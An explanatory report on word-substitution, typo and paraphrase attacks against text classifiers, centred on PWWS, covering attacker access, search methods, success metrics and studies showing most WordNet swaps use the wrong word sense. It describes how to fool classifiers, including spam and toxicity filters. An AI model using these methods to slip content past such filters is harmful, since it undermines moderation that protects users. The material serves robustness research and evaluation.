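# Adversarial attacks on text classifiers: word substitution, typo injection and paraphrase

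## Text classifiers, altered inputs and the measures of success

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text one label from a fixed list. Most current classifiers are neural networks trained on texts that people have labelled. Given a new text, the network computes a probability for each label and outputs the most probable one. Sentiment classifiers sort film or product reviews into positive and negative, topic classifiers sort news reports into subjects such as sport or business, and spam filters separate unwanted messages from legitimate ones. An adversarial attack changes the wording of a text so that the classifier gives it the wrong label, although a person reading the changed text would still label it correctly.

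Spammers were the first to attack text classifiers, and they altered their messages by hand. *TCAB* (2022), which introduces a large collection of attacks, dates the start of their filter evasion to nearly 20 years earlier. Software now does the rewriting, and researchers mostly test it on a few public datasets. The Movie Review set (MR) holds single sentences of about 20 words, IMDB holds whole film reviews of about 215 words, and AG News holds short news items on four topics. The usual targets are convolutional networks (CNNs), LSTMs (networks that read a text word by word) and BERT, a larger network first trained on a large amount of unlabelled text. These models do well on unaltered input. In *TextDecepter* (Saxena, 2020), BERT labels about 86% of MR and 92% of IMDB correctly.

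*TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) shows that replacing one word can reverse a classifier's prediction. A BERT sentiment classifier rated the phrase "Perfect performance by the actor" positive with 99% confidence. After an attack replaced "Perfect" with "Spotless", the classifier rated it negative with 100% confidence. The second phrase is an adversarial example, which is an altered input that the classifier mislabels although its correct label has not changed. The classifier under attack is called the victim classifier.

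The idea of an adversarial attack comes from image recognition. TextAttack's *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?* describes the standard example, a photograph of a pig that a network classifies as an airliner after a little calculated noise is added. An image is a grid of numbers, so an attacker can shift every pixel by an amount too small to see, and the altered picture still clearly shows a pig.

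Words are discrete, so an attacker has to choose among whole replacements; no word lies one hundredth of the way from "perfect" to "spotless". Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) also point out in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* that two different sequences of text are never entirely indistinguishable. The nearest thing to an exception is the homoglyph, a character from another alphabet that looks the same on screen, such as the Cyrillic "а" in place of the Latin one. Readers can see any other edit, and whether the altered text kept its meaning is a matter of judgement. Some attacks try to keep the text visually similar by changing a few letters, as a typist might, while others try to preserve its meaning as they replace words or rewrite sentences.

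### What the attacker can see

A white-box attacker has the classifier's parameters and can compute gradients, which show how a small change at each position in the input would affect the classifier's error. In *SEP-Attack*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) consider such access impractical against most deployed systems but useful for internal testing, where a model's owner attacks it to find weaknesses.

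A black-box attacker can only submit texts and observe the classifier's outputs, so how much those outputs reveal strongly affects the attack. In the score-based (or "soft-label") setting, the victim model returns its probabilities, and the attacker can find the important words by deleting them one at a time. Suppose a review scores 0.95 for "positive", but 0.60 after "wonderful" is deleted. The drop of 0.35 measures the word's importance, and the attack will start with that word.

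In the label-only (or "hard-label") setting, the victim returns only a label, such as "positive". Deleting one word seldom changes the label, so the deletion test shows almost nothing about which words matter, as Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) explain in *LimeAttack*. Most label-only attacks therefore start by replacing words at random until the label flips, which usually damages the text badly. They then improve the text by restoring original words or finding closer synonyms while the label stays wrong. LimeAttack instead hides random subsets of the words, records the victim's label for each variant, and fits a linear model to the results. Each word's coefficient estimates its importance.

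Which of the two settings is realistic depends on the product. Saxena notes that the commercial language services of Google, Amazon and Microsoft return scores, whereas a social-media platform that filters toxic comments shows only its decision. In *LBA*, Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026) give two reasons to limit the number of queries: each may cost money, and a stream of nearly identical texts can expose the attacker. A success rate is hard to interpret without the query limit. Zhu and colleagues allow 100 queries per text in their main tests, and under that limit LimeAttack succeeds on 29.2% of MR texts against BERT. With a limit of 1,000, it succeeds on 39.3%.

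In a transfer attack, the attacker needs no feedback from the victim while building examples. He works against surrogate models he controls, then gives the finished texts to the victim in the hope that it makes the same mistakes. Liu and colleagues use several surrogates at once, weight them differently to obtain varied candidates, and count a success if at least one selected candidate fools the victim.

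The names for these settings vary somewhat. Ahmed, Shareen and colleagues (2025) call one of the attacks in *destroR*, their study of Bangla sentiment classifiers, "gray-box", although it uses only labels and confidence scores. By the definitions used here, it is a score-based black-box attack.

### The four parts of an attack

Nearly all attacks in this field can be divided into the same four parts. Morris and colleagues built TextAttack, an open-source library of attacks, around this division, and the survey *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (2021) also uses it.

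The goal defines what counts as fooling the victim. Any wrong label counts in an untargeted attack, but a targeted attack must produce a particular one, such as "sport" for a report on an election. The transformation is the rule for proposing changes, such as replacing a word with a synonym or swapping two neighbouring letters. Constraints are tests that a changed text must pass. The search method determines which proposed changes to make and in what order.

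*Searching for a Search Method* (2020) defines the search space as the set of all altered texts that the transformation can produce and the constraints allow. Let x be the original text with correct label y, F the victim classifier, and C₁ to Cₙ the constraints. An untargeted attack looks for a text x′ that the transformation can produce, such that F(x′) ≠ y and every Cᵢ(x, x′) holds.

With 50 candidate replacements for each word of a 20-word review, and the option of leaving any word alone, there are 51²⁰ combinations, about 10³⁴, which is too many for any attack to try. The most common search method is greedy search, which ranks the words by importance, replaces the first with whichever candidate most lowers the classifier's score for the correct label, keeps that change and moves on to the next word. In the 20-word review, this takes 20 queries for the ranking and at most 1,000 for the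 replacements. Beam search keeps several partly altered texts at each step, and a genetic algorithm mutates and recombines a population of altered texts. Both can find combinations that a greedy search misses, but they usually need more queries.

The transformations and constraints use a few common tools. WordNet is a lexical database of English that groups words into sets of synonyms. Word embeddings represent each word as a vector, placing words with similar uses close together. Ordinary embeddings tend to place "good" and "bad" close together because they appear in similar contexts, so several attacks use "counter-fitted" embeddings, which move synonyms together and antonyms apart. A sentence encoder turns a sentence into one vector. The cosine of the angle between two such vectors, which is close to 1 when they point the same way, estimates how similar the sentences are in meaning. The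 usual encoder is the Universal Sentence Encoder.

A masked language model, of which BERT is the best-known example, is trained to predict hidden words from the words around them, so it can propose replacements that fit the sentence. The replacements need not keep the original meaning. For example, "delightful" and "dreadful" fit equally well in "the film was ___". Many modern classifiers split their input into pieces called subword tokens. A common word may be a single token, while a misspelt one is split into several that the classifier has rarely seen together.

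Five well-known attacks combine these parts as follows in the TextAttack library. All five also leave function words such as "the" and "of" unchanged.

| Attack | Transformation | Constraints | Search method |
|---|---|---|---|
| PWWS | WordNet synonyms | none further | greedy, by word importance |
| TextFooler | neighbours in counter-fitted embeddings | word-vector distance, part of speech, sentence-encoder similarity | greedy, by word importance |
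| BERT-Attack | words proposed by a masked language model | sentence-encoder similarity, cap on changed words | greedy, by word importance |
| HotFlip (word version) | words chosen by gradient | word-vector similarity, part of speech, cap on changed words | beam search |
| DeepWordBug | insertion, deletion, swap or substitution of letters | limit on the number of character edits | greedy, by word importance |

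Many attacks presented as new differ from earlier ones in only one or two of these parts. Published success rates are hard to compare because an attack can score higher through either a better search method or looser constraints.

### Which altered texts are allowed

In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris and colleagues sort the constraints into four kinds and illustrate each with a corrupted version of Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?"

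For the line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?", a constraint on meaning excludes "a winter's day", which changes what the line claims. A constraint on grammar excludes "Shall I compares thee", which is still understandable but contains an error the original did not. An overlap constraint limits how much the two texts may differ character by character, so it excludes a version that changes "summer's" to "5umm3r's" and alters other words in similar ways. The last constraint requires that the text not arouse suspicion. It excludes "Am I gonna compare thee", which keeps the meaning and is grammatical enough but would make a reader who knows the period suspect tampering.

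Not every attacker needs all four. Someone trying to get a copied essay past a plagiarism checker needs sound grammar, because a teacher will read the result. People who download a pirated document know that someone has altered it and do not mind, as long as they can follow the content. An attacker who uses misspellings does not try to keep the grammar correct and relies on changing only a few characters.

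Even a constraint that perfectly preserved meaning would not always preserve the correct label. Morris and colleagues imagine a classifier that distinguishes modern from Early Modern English. Replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps a passage's meaning but changes its correct label. Such cases should be rare in sentiment and topic classification, which is why most attacks use preserved meaning as a proxy for a preserved label.

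Software cannot check meaning directly, so attacks rely on thresholds for measures meant to track it. TextAttack's version of BAE, an attack that takes its replacements from a masked language model, requires a cosine similarity of at least 0.94 from the Universal Sentence Encoder. Its version of BERT-Attack, a similar attack, requires only 0.2 from the same encoder. BAE applies the test to a window of 15 words and BERT-Attack to the whole text, so the two thresholds are not strictly comparable, but a minimum of 0.2 will reject very little. Ahmed and colleagues use a threshold of 0.7 with a different encoder and cap changes at 20% of tokens for their word-level attack. Zhu and colleagues count an attack as successful only if it changed fewer than 10% of the words. None of these values is wrong in itself, but success rates measured under different limits cannot be compared directly. Morris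 and colleagues found that stricter thresholds reduced one attack's success rate from above 80% to below 20%.

### Counting successes

After-attack accuracy is the share of all test texts that the victim still classifies correctly after the attack. Attack success rate is the share of texts classified correctly before the attack for which the attack finds a change that flips the label. The success rate excludes texts that the victim already misclassified because they have no correct label to flip.

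In a hypothetical test of 1,000 texts, the victim classifier labels 900 correctly before the attack and 180 afterwards. Its after-attack accuracy is 180/1,000 = 18%. The attack flips 720 of the 900 correctly labeled texts, a success rate of 80%.

Some papers calculate the success rate differently. The formula that Zhu and colleagues print divides all wrong answers by all texts, which gives 820/1,000 = 82% if the sample includes the 100 texts that the victim had already misclassified. Saxena subtracts after-attack accuracy from original accuracy, which gives 72 percentage points. The gap can be wider in practice. TextAttack documents a run of DeepWordBug on 200 film-review sentences, of which the victim, an LSTM, labelled 157 correctly before the attack and 29 after it. For that run, the first method gives 85.5% and the second gives 64 percentage points.

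| Way of counting | Invented example | DeepWordBug run |
|---|---|---|
| flipped texts ÷ originally correct texts | 720/900 = 80% | 128/157 = 81.5% |
| all wrong answers ÷ all texts | 820/1,000 = 82% | 171/200 = 85.5% |
| accuracy before minus accuracy after | 90 − 18 = 72 points | 78.5 − 14.5 = 64 points |

Under the second method, an attack that does nothing scores 40% against a classifier that is right 60% of the time. This report uses the first method throughout and notes where a paper uses a different one.

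Three further measures describe what it took for an attack to succeed. The first, the perturbed-word rate, is the number of changed words divided by the number of words in the text. In the DeepWordBug run it averaged 15.5%, or about three words in a sentence of 19. The rate depends heavily on text length. Saxena's attack changed between 10% and 16% of the words in MR sentences but only about 3% in IMDB reviews, which still comes to six or seven words. The rate also counts all changed words equally, although inserting a single "not" can alter a sentence's meaning more than substituting five harmless synonyms.

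Similarity is usually the cosine between a sentence encoder's embeddings of the original and altered texts, averaged over the altered texts. On a standard test of sentence similarity, the Universal Sentence Encoder's scores correlate with human ratings at 0.78, according to Morris and colleagues, so the measure is informative but far from guaranteed to be right for any one sentence. Query count is the number of texts the attack submits to the victim classifier for each input; DeepWordBug needed 32.7 on average. All three averages commonly cover only successful attacks, so an attack that gives up early on difficult texts can look subtle and seem to need few queries.

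None of these figures establishes that the correct label stayed the same after the attack; people have to read the texts to check that. Zhu and colleagues asked human judges to label the sentiment of 200 adversarial examples that LimeAttack made from MR sentences. The judges agreed with the official label for 76.7% of the altered texts and 81.2% of the originals. The attack therefore reduced agreement by only 4.5 percentage points, though the judges disagreed with the dataset on nearly a fifth of the original sentences.

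Other attacks succeed far less often under a stricter measure. *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* (2023) proposes a success rate that accounts for whether the true label changed and whether a defence would have noticed the edit. On MNLI, a dataset in which the classifier must decide whether one sentence follows from another, the usual success rate against the language model GPT2-XL was 94.9%, while the stricter rate was 6%. For three of the five attacks tested, edits changed the true label in about 40% of cases on average. The defence caught more than 75% of the altered texts from every attack except BAE. Entailment labels are easier to change than sentiment labels, since a small edit to one sentence can break its relation to the other. On AG News the correction was smaller, at 20.3% of examples.

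### What a failed attack leaves open

A single valid adversarial example proves that the victim model errs. An attack that finds none within its constraints and query limit does not prove the model robust, because a stronger attack might still succeed.

In *Evasion Attacks*, Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026) trained DistilBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, to recognise spam in text messages with 98.75% accuracy. They then applied a fixed series of edits to a few spam messages, writing "netw0rk" for "network" and adding stray spaces and a polite closing phrase. The classifier still marked every message as spam. However, the edits were the same regardless of the classifier's output, so the test involved no search, and they do not claim that the filter would withstand a real attack. Their other experiment, on images of handwritten digits, did use searches. With each pixel allowed to move by at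 most 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, an attack that took one step along the gradient reduced the classifier's accuracy to 60.20%. An attack that took 20 smaller steps under the same limit reduced it to 32.47%, a difference due entirely to the search.

Tests on text show the same pattern less clearly, because the constraints usually vary too. Morris and colleagues used five methods from their library to attack an LSTM sentiment classifier that was 77.30% accurate on clean text. Its accuracy fell to 64.57% under HotFlip and 2.23% under TextFooler. With HotFlip alone, the classifier might have seemed fairly robust. Part of the gap comes from HotFlip's limit on the number of changed words, which TextFooler lacks. In *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026), a genetic search lowered the accuracy of three classifiers more than BAE did, but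 it used just under twice as many queries and produced texts slightly less similar to the originals.

After-attack accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the victim's accuracy under the best possible attack with the same constraints, provided the altered texts kept their labels. A lower bound requires a proof that covers every allowed change, and certified accuracy is the share of texts for which such a proof succeeds.

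## PWWS: replacing words with dictionary synonyms

PWWS (probability weighted word saliency) is a score-based black-box attack that replaces words with synonyms from WordNet. Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019) introduced it in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, and later papers still use it as a baseline. They wanted altered texts with no misspelt words, no grammatical errors and no significant change in meaning. They left misspelling attacks out of their comparison because a spell check can undo them. A dictionary synonym is correctly spelt and often fits the sentence, but whether it keeps the meaning depends on the context. Most later criticism of PWWS is about whether its substitutions preserve meaning.

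### How the attack works

PWWS first collects candidate replacements for each word wᵢ of the text x, starting with its synonyms in WordNet. If the word is a named entity, such as a person, place, organisation or number, the attack also adds the most frequent entity of the same type in texts with a different label. For example, it may replace any number in a negative film review with 7, the most frequent number in the positive reviews. Words without candidates stay unchanged.

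The attack then tries each candidate in the original text, with every other word unchanged, and records the victim's probability for the correct label y. The candidate that lowers this probability most becomes the word's proposed substitute. If x*ᵢ is the text with only that one change, the drop is

ΔP*ᵢ = P(y | x) − P(y | x*ᵢ).

A second measurement is the word's saliency. The attack replaces wᵢ with a marker for an unknown word, which gives the text x̂ᵢ, and again records the drop:

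Sᵢ = P(y | x) − P(y | x̂ᵢ).

Saliency measures how much the victim classifier relies on the word, while ΔP* measures how much the best available synonym lowers the probability of the true class. The two can differ widely, because a word can be decisive for the classifier even when replacing it with any of its synonyms barely changes the output.

PWWS multiplies the two quantities to obtain a score for each word:

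Hᵢ = softmax(S)ᵢ · ΔP*ᵢ, where softmax(S)ᵢ = exp(Sᵢ) / Σₖ exp(Sₖ).

The softmax turns the saliencies into positive weights that add up to 1. The attack sorts the words by H, from highest to lowest, and substitutes the proposed synonyms one at a time until the label flips. If it runs out of words first, the attack fails. It does not revise its choice of synonyms as it goes, although the best synonym in the original sentence may no longer be the best once other words have changed.

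In an invented example, a classifier rates the review "This film was surprisingly good" positive with probability 0.90. The words "this" and "was" have no candidates, and the measurements for the other words are as follows.

| Word | Saliency S | Softmax weight | Best substitute | ΔP* | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| This | 0 | 0.173 | none | – | – |
| film | 0.02 | 0.177 | movie | 0.01 | 0.002 |
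| was | 0 | 0.173 | none | – | – |
| surprisingly | 0.10 | 0.191 | amazingly | 0.15 | 0.029 |
| good | 0.50 | 0.286 | respectable | 0.30 | 0.086 |

"Good" has the highest score, so the attack replaces it first, with "respectable". The probability of "positive" falls to 0.60, which is not enough to change the label, so the attack then replaces "surprisingly" with "amazingly". If the two drops add up, the probability is now 0.45 and the classifier labels "This film was amazingly respectable" negative. Two of the five words have changed, a perturbed-word rate of 40%. A reader would still take the sentence as praise, though weaker than before.

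The saliency of "good" is 25 times that of "film", but its softmax weight is only 1.6 times as large. The weights of two words i and j differ by a factor of exp(Sᵢ − Sⱼ). Each saliency is P(y | x) minus another probability, so the difference between two saliencies is the difference between two probabilities and cannot exceed 1. The factor is therefore at most e, or about 2.7. ΔP* has no such limit on its ratio, and here it is 30 times larger for "good" than for "film". Saliency can change the order of two words only if their ΔP* values are within a factor of 2.7 of each other, so ΔP* largely determines the order, even though the attack is named for word saliency.

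### What the ordering costs

PWWS computes ΔP* for every word, so it has to test every candidate for every word before it changes anything. For a text of n words, it needs one query for the original, n for the saliencies, one for each candidate and at most n more during the replacement. A 20-word review with 50 candidates per word takes 1,021 queries before the first replacement. An attack that ranks words by deletion tests candidates only for the words it reaches, so it needs 21 queries for the ranking and 171 in total if three replacements are enough.

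Measured query counts show the same gap. *BufferSearch* (2023), which proposes an attack that needs fewer queries, reports that PWWS averaged about 285, 1,856 and 3,303 queries per text on three datasets. TextFooler, which ranks words by deletion, averaged about 98, 384 and 441 on the same datasets.

*Searching for a Search Method* tested whether the extra queries raise the success rate. It compared several ways of ordering the words, keeping the candidates and constraints the same. The results below are for BERT on Yelp reviews of restaurants and other businesses, and on the short MR sentences. The candidates came from WordNet and had to pass a part-of-speech test and a sentence-encoder test.

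| Search method | Yelp: success rate | Yelp: queries | MR: success rate | MR: queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 53.9% | 118 | 53.4% | 24 |
| Order by deletion | 54.3% | 238 | 54.0% | 40 |
| PWWS order | 58.2% | 395 | 58.2% | 71 |
| Full greedy search | 63.2% | 1,480 | 59.4% | 69 |

Full greedy search tests every single-word change again after each replacement. On the short sentences it beat PWWS with slightly fewer queries, and on the longer reviews it scored five points higher but used nearly four times as many queries. The PWWS order beat a random order by less than five points on each dataset. None of these searches limited the number of changed words, so even a search in random order eventually reached the important ones.

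The order mattered much more when the replacements came from HowNet, another lexical database and a richer source of candidates. The PWWS order then succeeded on 95.1% of the Yelp reviews and the random order on 72.3%. On MR the figures were 73.6% and 48.8%. *Searching for a Search Method* concludes that PWWS often does worse than simple greedy search in both success and speed. The figures support this for short texts, but for long ones PWWS is a compromise between the faster rankings and the full search.

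### Results on three datasets

Ren and colleagues attacked CNN and LSTM classifiers for IMDB film reviews, AG's News and Yahoo! Answers, a collection of questions and answers in ten subject categories. One of the CNNs, the "char-CNN", reads single characters instead of words. The researchers generated 2,000 adversarial examples with each attack.

The PWWS paper compares the method with four simpler attacks that use the same source of synonyms. The random attack replaces words with arbitrary synonyms until the label changes. The gradient attack, which needs white-box access, estimates the effect of each synonym from the classifier's gradients instead of testing it. The other two use the same best substitutes as PWWS, but one replaces words from left to right and the other in order of saliency alone. Because all five attacks have the same candidate synonyms, differences in their results come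 from how they search.

The table gives the accuracy of each victim before and after each attack.

| Dataset and victim | Original | PWWS | By saliency | Left to right | Gradient | Random | Words replaced by PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, word-CNN | 86.55% | 5.50% | 9.64% | 10.00% | 37.43% | 45.36% | 3.81% |
| IMDB, two-way LSTM | 84.86% | 2.00% | 3.93% | 3.57% | 14.57% | 37.79% | 3.38% |
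| AG's News, char-CNN | 89.70% | 56.30% | 62.45% | 58.50% | 72.14% | 67.80% | 18.93% |
| AG's News, word-CNN | 90.56% | 56.72% | 59.70% | 60.70% | 73.63% | 74.13% | 16.76% |
| Yahoo! Answers, LSTM | 92.00% | 53.00% | 62.50% | 62.50% | 73.80% | 74.50% | 35.10% |
| Yahoo! Answers, word-CNN | 96.01% | 57.71% | 66.67% | 69.15% | 80.10% | 82.09% | 25.43% |

If the accuracies before and after the attack were measured on the same texts, the attack success rate is about 94% for the word-CNN on IMDB, 37% for the word-CNN on AG's News and 42% for the LSTM on Yahoo! Answers. Ren and colleagues observe that the attack works less well with many categories than with two. Length probably also matters, since a film review has many more words to replace than a short news item.

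Replacing words with random synonyms lowers the word-CNN's accuracy on IMDB from 86.55% to 45.36%. Testing each word's synonyms and inserting the best one, working from left to right, lowers it to 10.00%, and using the PWWS order instead lowers it by another 4.5 points. The order matters more on Yahoo! Answers, where it lowers accuracy by a further 9.5 points for the LSTM and 11.4 for the word-CNN. On IMDB, the PWWS order also requires fewer replacements. Against the word-CNN, PWWS replaces 3.81% of the words and the left-to-right attack replaces 15.06%, which is about 12 words instead of 49 in a review of average length (325.6 words). Against the LSTM, the difference is small, at 3.38% and 4.34%.

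The replacement rates for the other two datasets are much higher. On Yahoo! Answers, where texts average 108 words, PWWS replaced more than a third of the words and fooled the LSTM on fewer than half of the questions. Ren and colleagues list an average of 278.6 words for AG's News, but a later count gives 38.57, so the larger number may be a count of characters. If the smaller number is right, PWWS changed six or seven words in each news item.

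One of the printed Yahoo! examples also raises doubts about the victim model. The LSTM assigned the original question to "Business and Finance" with 10.04% confidence and the altered one to "Games and Recreation" with 10.01%. The substitutions included "Jigger" for "Pony" in the name of the toy My Little Pony and "mainframe" for "CPU" in "CPU cache". With ten categories, a classifier with no preference would give each one 10%, so even a weak attack could change a decision this close.

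To test transfer, Ren and colleagues built examples against the word-CNN on IMDB and gave them to three other classifiers: one with an additional layer, one with pretrained word embeddings, and the two-way LSTM. PWWS examples did slightly worse than those of the rival attacks against the first and third. However, the rivals had changed several times as many words, and PWWS stops as soon as it fools the model it is attacking. When every attack had to replace 10% of the words, PWWS examples transferred clearly better than the others, which suggests that the words it ranks highly matter to other classifiers too.

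### The human check and the printed examples

To test whether people notice the changes, Ren and colleagues hired six workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. The workers labeled a mix of 100 original texts and the 100 altered versions for each of three victim models. They also rated from 1 to 5 how likely it was that a machine had modified each text.

| Victim | Texts | Accuracy of workers | Accuracy of victim | Suspicion of a machine (1–5) |
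|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, word-CNN | original | 98.0% | 99.0% | 1.80 |
| | altered | 93.0% | 22.0% | 2.50 |
| IMDB, two-way LSTM | original | 93.0% | 86.0% | 1.70 |
| | altered | 88.0% | 12.0% | 2.08 |
| AG's News, char-CNN | original | 63.9% | 81.0% | 2.62 |
| | altered | 58.0% | 69.0% | 2.89 |

On film reviews, the workers' accuracy fell by five points and the classifiers' by more than 70, which is good evidence that most of the altered reviews kept their sentiment. The news result is much weaker evidence, because the char-CNN still labelled 69 of the 100 altered items correctly, so most of the texts the workers judged were not adversarial examples.

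Ren and colleagues never showed the workers an original and its altered version side by side or asked whether the two meant the same. They used the suspicion rating instead. The rating rose in all three groups, which they attributed to synonyms that are less accurate than the original words. They named a more careful human study of similarity as future work.

In one of the PWWS paper's examples, a reviewer tells people not to watch a film, complains about its songs and says he gave it 1/10. PWWS replaced "1/10" with "7", and the classifier switched from rating the review negative with about 82% confidence to rating it positive with 89.77%. A person who reads the whole review will still call it negative, so the edit passes the test that the workers took. But the edit also replaced the plainest statement of the reviewer's opinion with a favourable score. A classifier that treats a score of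 7 as a sign of approval is handling that part of the text correctly.

This edit follows from the named-entity rule, which selects entities typical of a different label. Sometimes the result is harmless. In another negative review, the writer needed "three" attempts to get through the film, and the attack changed the number to 7. In a third, it changed a film's 18 certificate to a "7 certificate", which does not exist in Britain.

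The WordNet replacements are just as uneven. Replacing "nuclear" with "atomic" or "hilarious" with "uproarious" preserves the meaning. "Police headman" for "police chief" and "excitability" for the "volatility" of the biotech sector are odd but understandable. In a positive review that began by calling a film "funny as hell", PWWS changed the phrase to "laughable as hell", which many readers would take as an insult.

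Chiramal and Soh (2025) give worse examples in *A Grey-box Text Attack Framework using Explainable AI*. When they ran the TextAttack version of PWWS against a sentiment classifier, it changed a director's "tremendous skill" to "terrible skill", and a film with enough twists to "make the formula feel fresh" to one with enough to "crap the formula feel fresh". "Tremendous" and "terrible" can both mean "extreme", and small children use "make" to mean "defecate". Both replacements are real dictionary synonyms, but for meanings the original words do not have in these sentences.

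### The TextAttack version

Many later results come from the TextAttack library's version of PWWS, which omits the original's named-entity swaps because they require the full dataset and its correct labels in advance. An attacker who can only query the classifier would not have these, so the original PWWS is a black-box attack only if the attacker has his own labelled texts. The library version also does not replace function words or change any word twice.

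TextAttack's ordering formula also differs slightly. It multiplies the softmax weight by the score after the swap, 1 − P(y | x*ᵢ), instead of the drop ΔP*ᵢ. This adds the same constant, 1 − P(y | x), to every word's ΔP* before weighting. The order in the invented review stays the same, but saliency has more influence when P(y | x) is low. Suppose P(y | x) is 0.55, word A has a ΔP* of 0.10, word B has 0.05, and B's weight is 1.5 times A's. Taking A's weight as 1, the original formula scores A at 0.10 and B at 0.075, so A goes first. The library's formula scores A at 0.55 and B at 0.75, so B goes first. The library's greedy search also chooses the best substitute again when it reaches each word, whereas the original algorithm keeps the substitutes it chose at the start.

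*A Strong Baseline for Query Efficient Attacks in a Black Box Setting* (Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi, 2021) lists a part-of-speech test as the constraint for PWWS. TextAttack's recipe has no such test, so it can replace a verb with a noun, which may change the sentence's meaning.

### Synonyms for the wrong sense

WordNet groups synonyms by word sense, and most common words have several senses. PWWS pools the synonyms of all of them. Chiang and Lee (2022) illustrate the problem in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* with the sentence "I highly recommend it". The synonym of "recommend" is "commend" when it means expressing a good opinion, but "urge" or "advocate" when it means pushing for something. An attack that ignores senses may produce "I highly urge it".

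To measure how often this happens, Chiang and Lee examined a public collection of adversarial examples that another group had made with TextAttack. It includes PWWS attacks against BERT on the AG's News test set of 7,600 items, with an attack success rate of 57.25%. The 4,140 successful examples contained 26,600 replaced words.

Chiang and Lee used a standard language-processing toolkit to determine the sense of each original word in its sentence. They counted a swap as matched if the replacement was a synonym for that sense, and as mismatched if it was a synonym only for some other sense. They set aside replacements that were just another form of the same word, such as "recommendation" for "recommend".

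Of the swaps, 5,398 (20.2%) matched the sense of the original word, while 20,055 (75.4%) did not. About 3.8% were other forms of the same word, most of them ungrammatical in context. One headline about a company that "Wins Grant to Study Peptides" became "profits yield to bailiwick Peptides". In another item, about a scientist analysing a politician's blood, the attack replaced "blood" with "lineage". Chiang and Lee conclude that the high success rate is unsurprising, since most of the replacements are highly questionable.

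The finding also holds for other models. A second count in the paper's appendix also covers a CNN, an LSTM and RoBERTa (a retrained variant of BERT), and includes a category for swaps that fit none of the others. Depending on the model, matched swaps made up 15.7% to 16.8% of the total, and mismatched ones 70.2% to 74.5%.

These percentages may overstate the mismatched share, because programs that determine word senses make mistakes and WordNet separates senses so finely that a synonym for a neighbouring sense may be acceptable. But a matched synonym can also fail, as Chiang and Lee acknowledge, because it may not combine with the words around it. They also studied the library version, which replaced the verb "study" with the noun "bailiwick", a change that a part-of-speech test would have prevented. It is unknown how the original code would have scored.

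A mismatched swap does not necessarily change the correct label either. "Around the cosmos" is poor English for "Around the world", but a news item about the poisoning of a Ukrainian presidential candidate still belongs under world news. Chiang and Lee's count is therefore compatible with the earlier human check. The workers could mostly still tell what label a text deserved, even though most of the replacements were wrong in context. Neither study shows how often PWWS would succeed if it could use only synonyms for the right sense, and Chiang and Lee did not rerun the attack with that restriction.

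### Other sources of candidates, and the filters

Chiang and Lee ran the same test on candidates from other attacks that do not use WordNet. They took the words that TextFooler had replaced in AG's News items and used three methods to produce 30 candidates for each. The first takes the word's nearest neighbours in counter-fitted word embeddings. The second hides the word and uses BERT to predict it. The third gives BERT the complete sentence and takes its most probable words for that position. The table gives the average number of words of each kind among the 30.

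| Source of the 30 candidates | Synonym, right sense | Synonym, wrong sense | Antonym | Form of the same word | Anything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter-fitted embeddings | 0.22 | 1.01 | 0 | 1.55 | 27.22 |
| BERT, word hidden | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.57 | 28.93 |
| BERT, word visible | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.09 | 1.19 | 27.99 |

In a headline about a private space team, the embeddings suggested replacing "Private" with "Soldier", and BERT, with the word hidden, suggested "google". Some words in the last column are better. In "Team Sets Launch Date", BERT's suggestion "announces" would work well, although it is not a dictionary synonym of "sets". Chiang and Lee did not have people rate these words, so the table shows how few candidates are WordNet synonyms but not exactly how many are unusable.

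The attacks apply constraints after proposing candidates, so the replacements in successful examples could be better than the candidates overall. TextFooler-Adj is a version of TextFooler with much stricter constraints. The replacements in successful attacks on BERT on AG's News were as follows.

| Attack | Synonym, right sense | Synonym, wrong sense | Antonym | Form of the same word | Anything else |
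|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PWWS | 16.2% | 73.2% | 0% | 3.9% | 6.7% |
| TextFooler | 0.8% | 3.3% | 0% | 5.0% | 90.9% |
| BAE | 0.9% | 1.6% | 0.3% | 7.7% | 89.4% |
| TextFooler-Adj | 4.3% | 9.6% | 0% | 43.2% | 42.9% |

PWWS is the best of the four by this measure, but the comparison is biased in its favour because the measure uses the same dictionary that PWWS takes its candidate words from.

Chiang and Lee then examined why the constraints let through so many bad replacements, starting with the similarity of word embeddings. They measured how well a similarity threshold separates synonyms for the right sense from each kind of bad replacement, using the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1.0 for a perfect filter and 0.5 for guessing. The threshold filtered out antonyms almost perfectly (0.980), as counter-fitting is meant to ensure, and did well against random words, both common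 (0.900) and rare (0.919). It scored only 0.627 against synonyms for the wrong sense and 0.433 against other forms of the same word. A score below 0.5 means that these forms tend to lie closer to the original word than valid synonyms do, so a stricter threshold will remove a larger share of the valid synonyms.

The sentence encoder did worse. Chiang and Lee replaced one to ten words in each news item, using one kind of replacement at a time, and compared the result with the original using the Universal Sentence Encoder. Even with random common words, the cosine similarity stayed roughly above 0.80, while many attacks set their threshold at around 0.85 or lower. Antonyms scored about as high as synonyms, and the scores did not distinguish synonyms for the right sense of a word from those for the wrong one. Comparing whole texts instead of 15-word windows raised the similarities further.

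Chiang and Lee repeated the test with four other encoders. Two small ones, trained on human ratings of sentence similarity, were better on average at telling antonyms from synonyms. None of the four reliably distinguished the right sense of a word from the wrong one. Chiang and Lee did not find this surprising, because most encoders never learn to separate sentences that share nearly all their words.

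The last filter they examined was LanguageTool, an open-source grammar checker that TextFooler-Adj uses to reject replacements that introduce new errors. They took 1,039 news items in which it found no mistakes and put verbs into the wrong form, an average of 4.37 per item. LanguageTool reported 0.97 errors per item. Many of TextFooler-Adj's replacements are other forms of the same word, such as "Voted" for "Vote" in a headline, because the strict similarity thresholds favour such changes and the grammar checker misses them.

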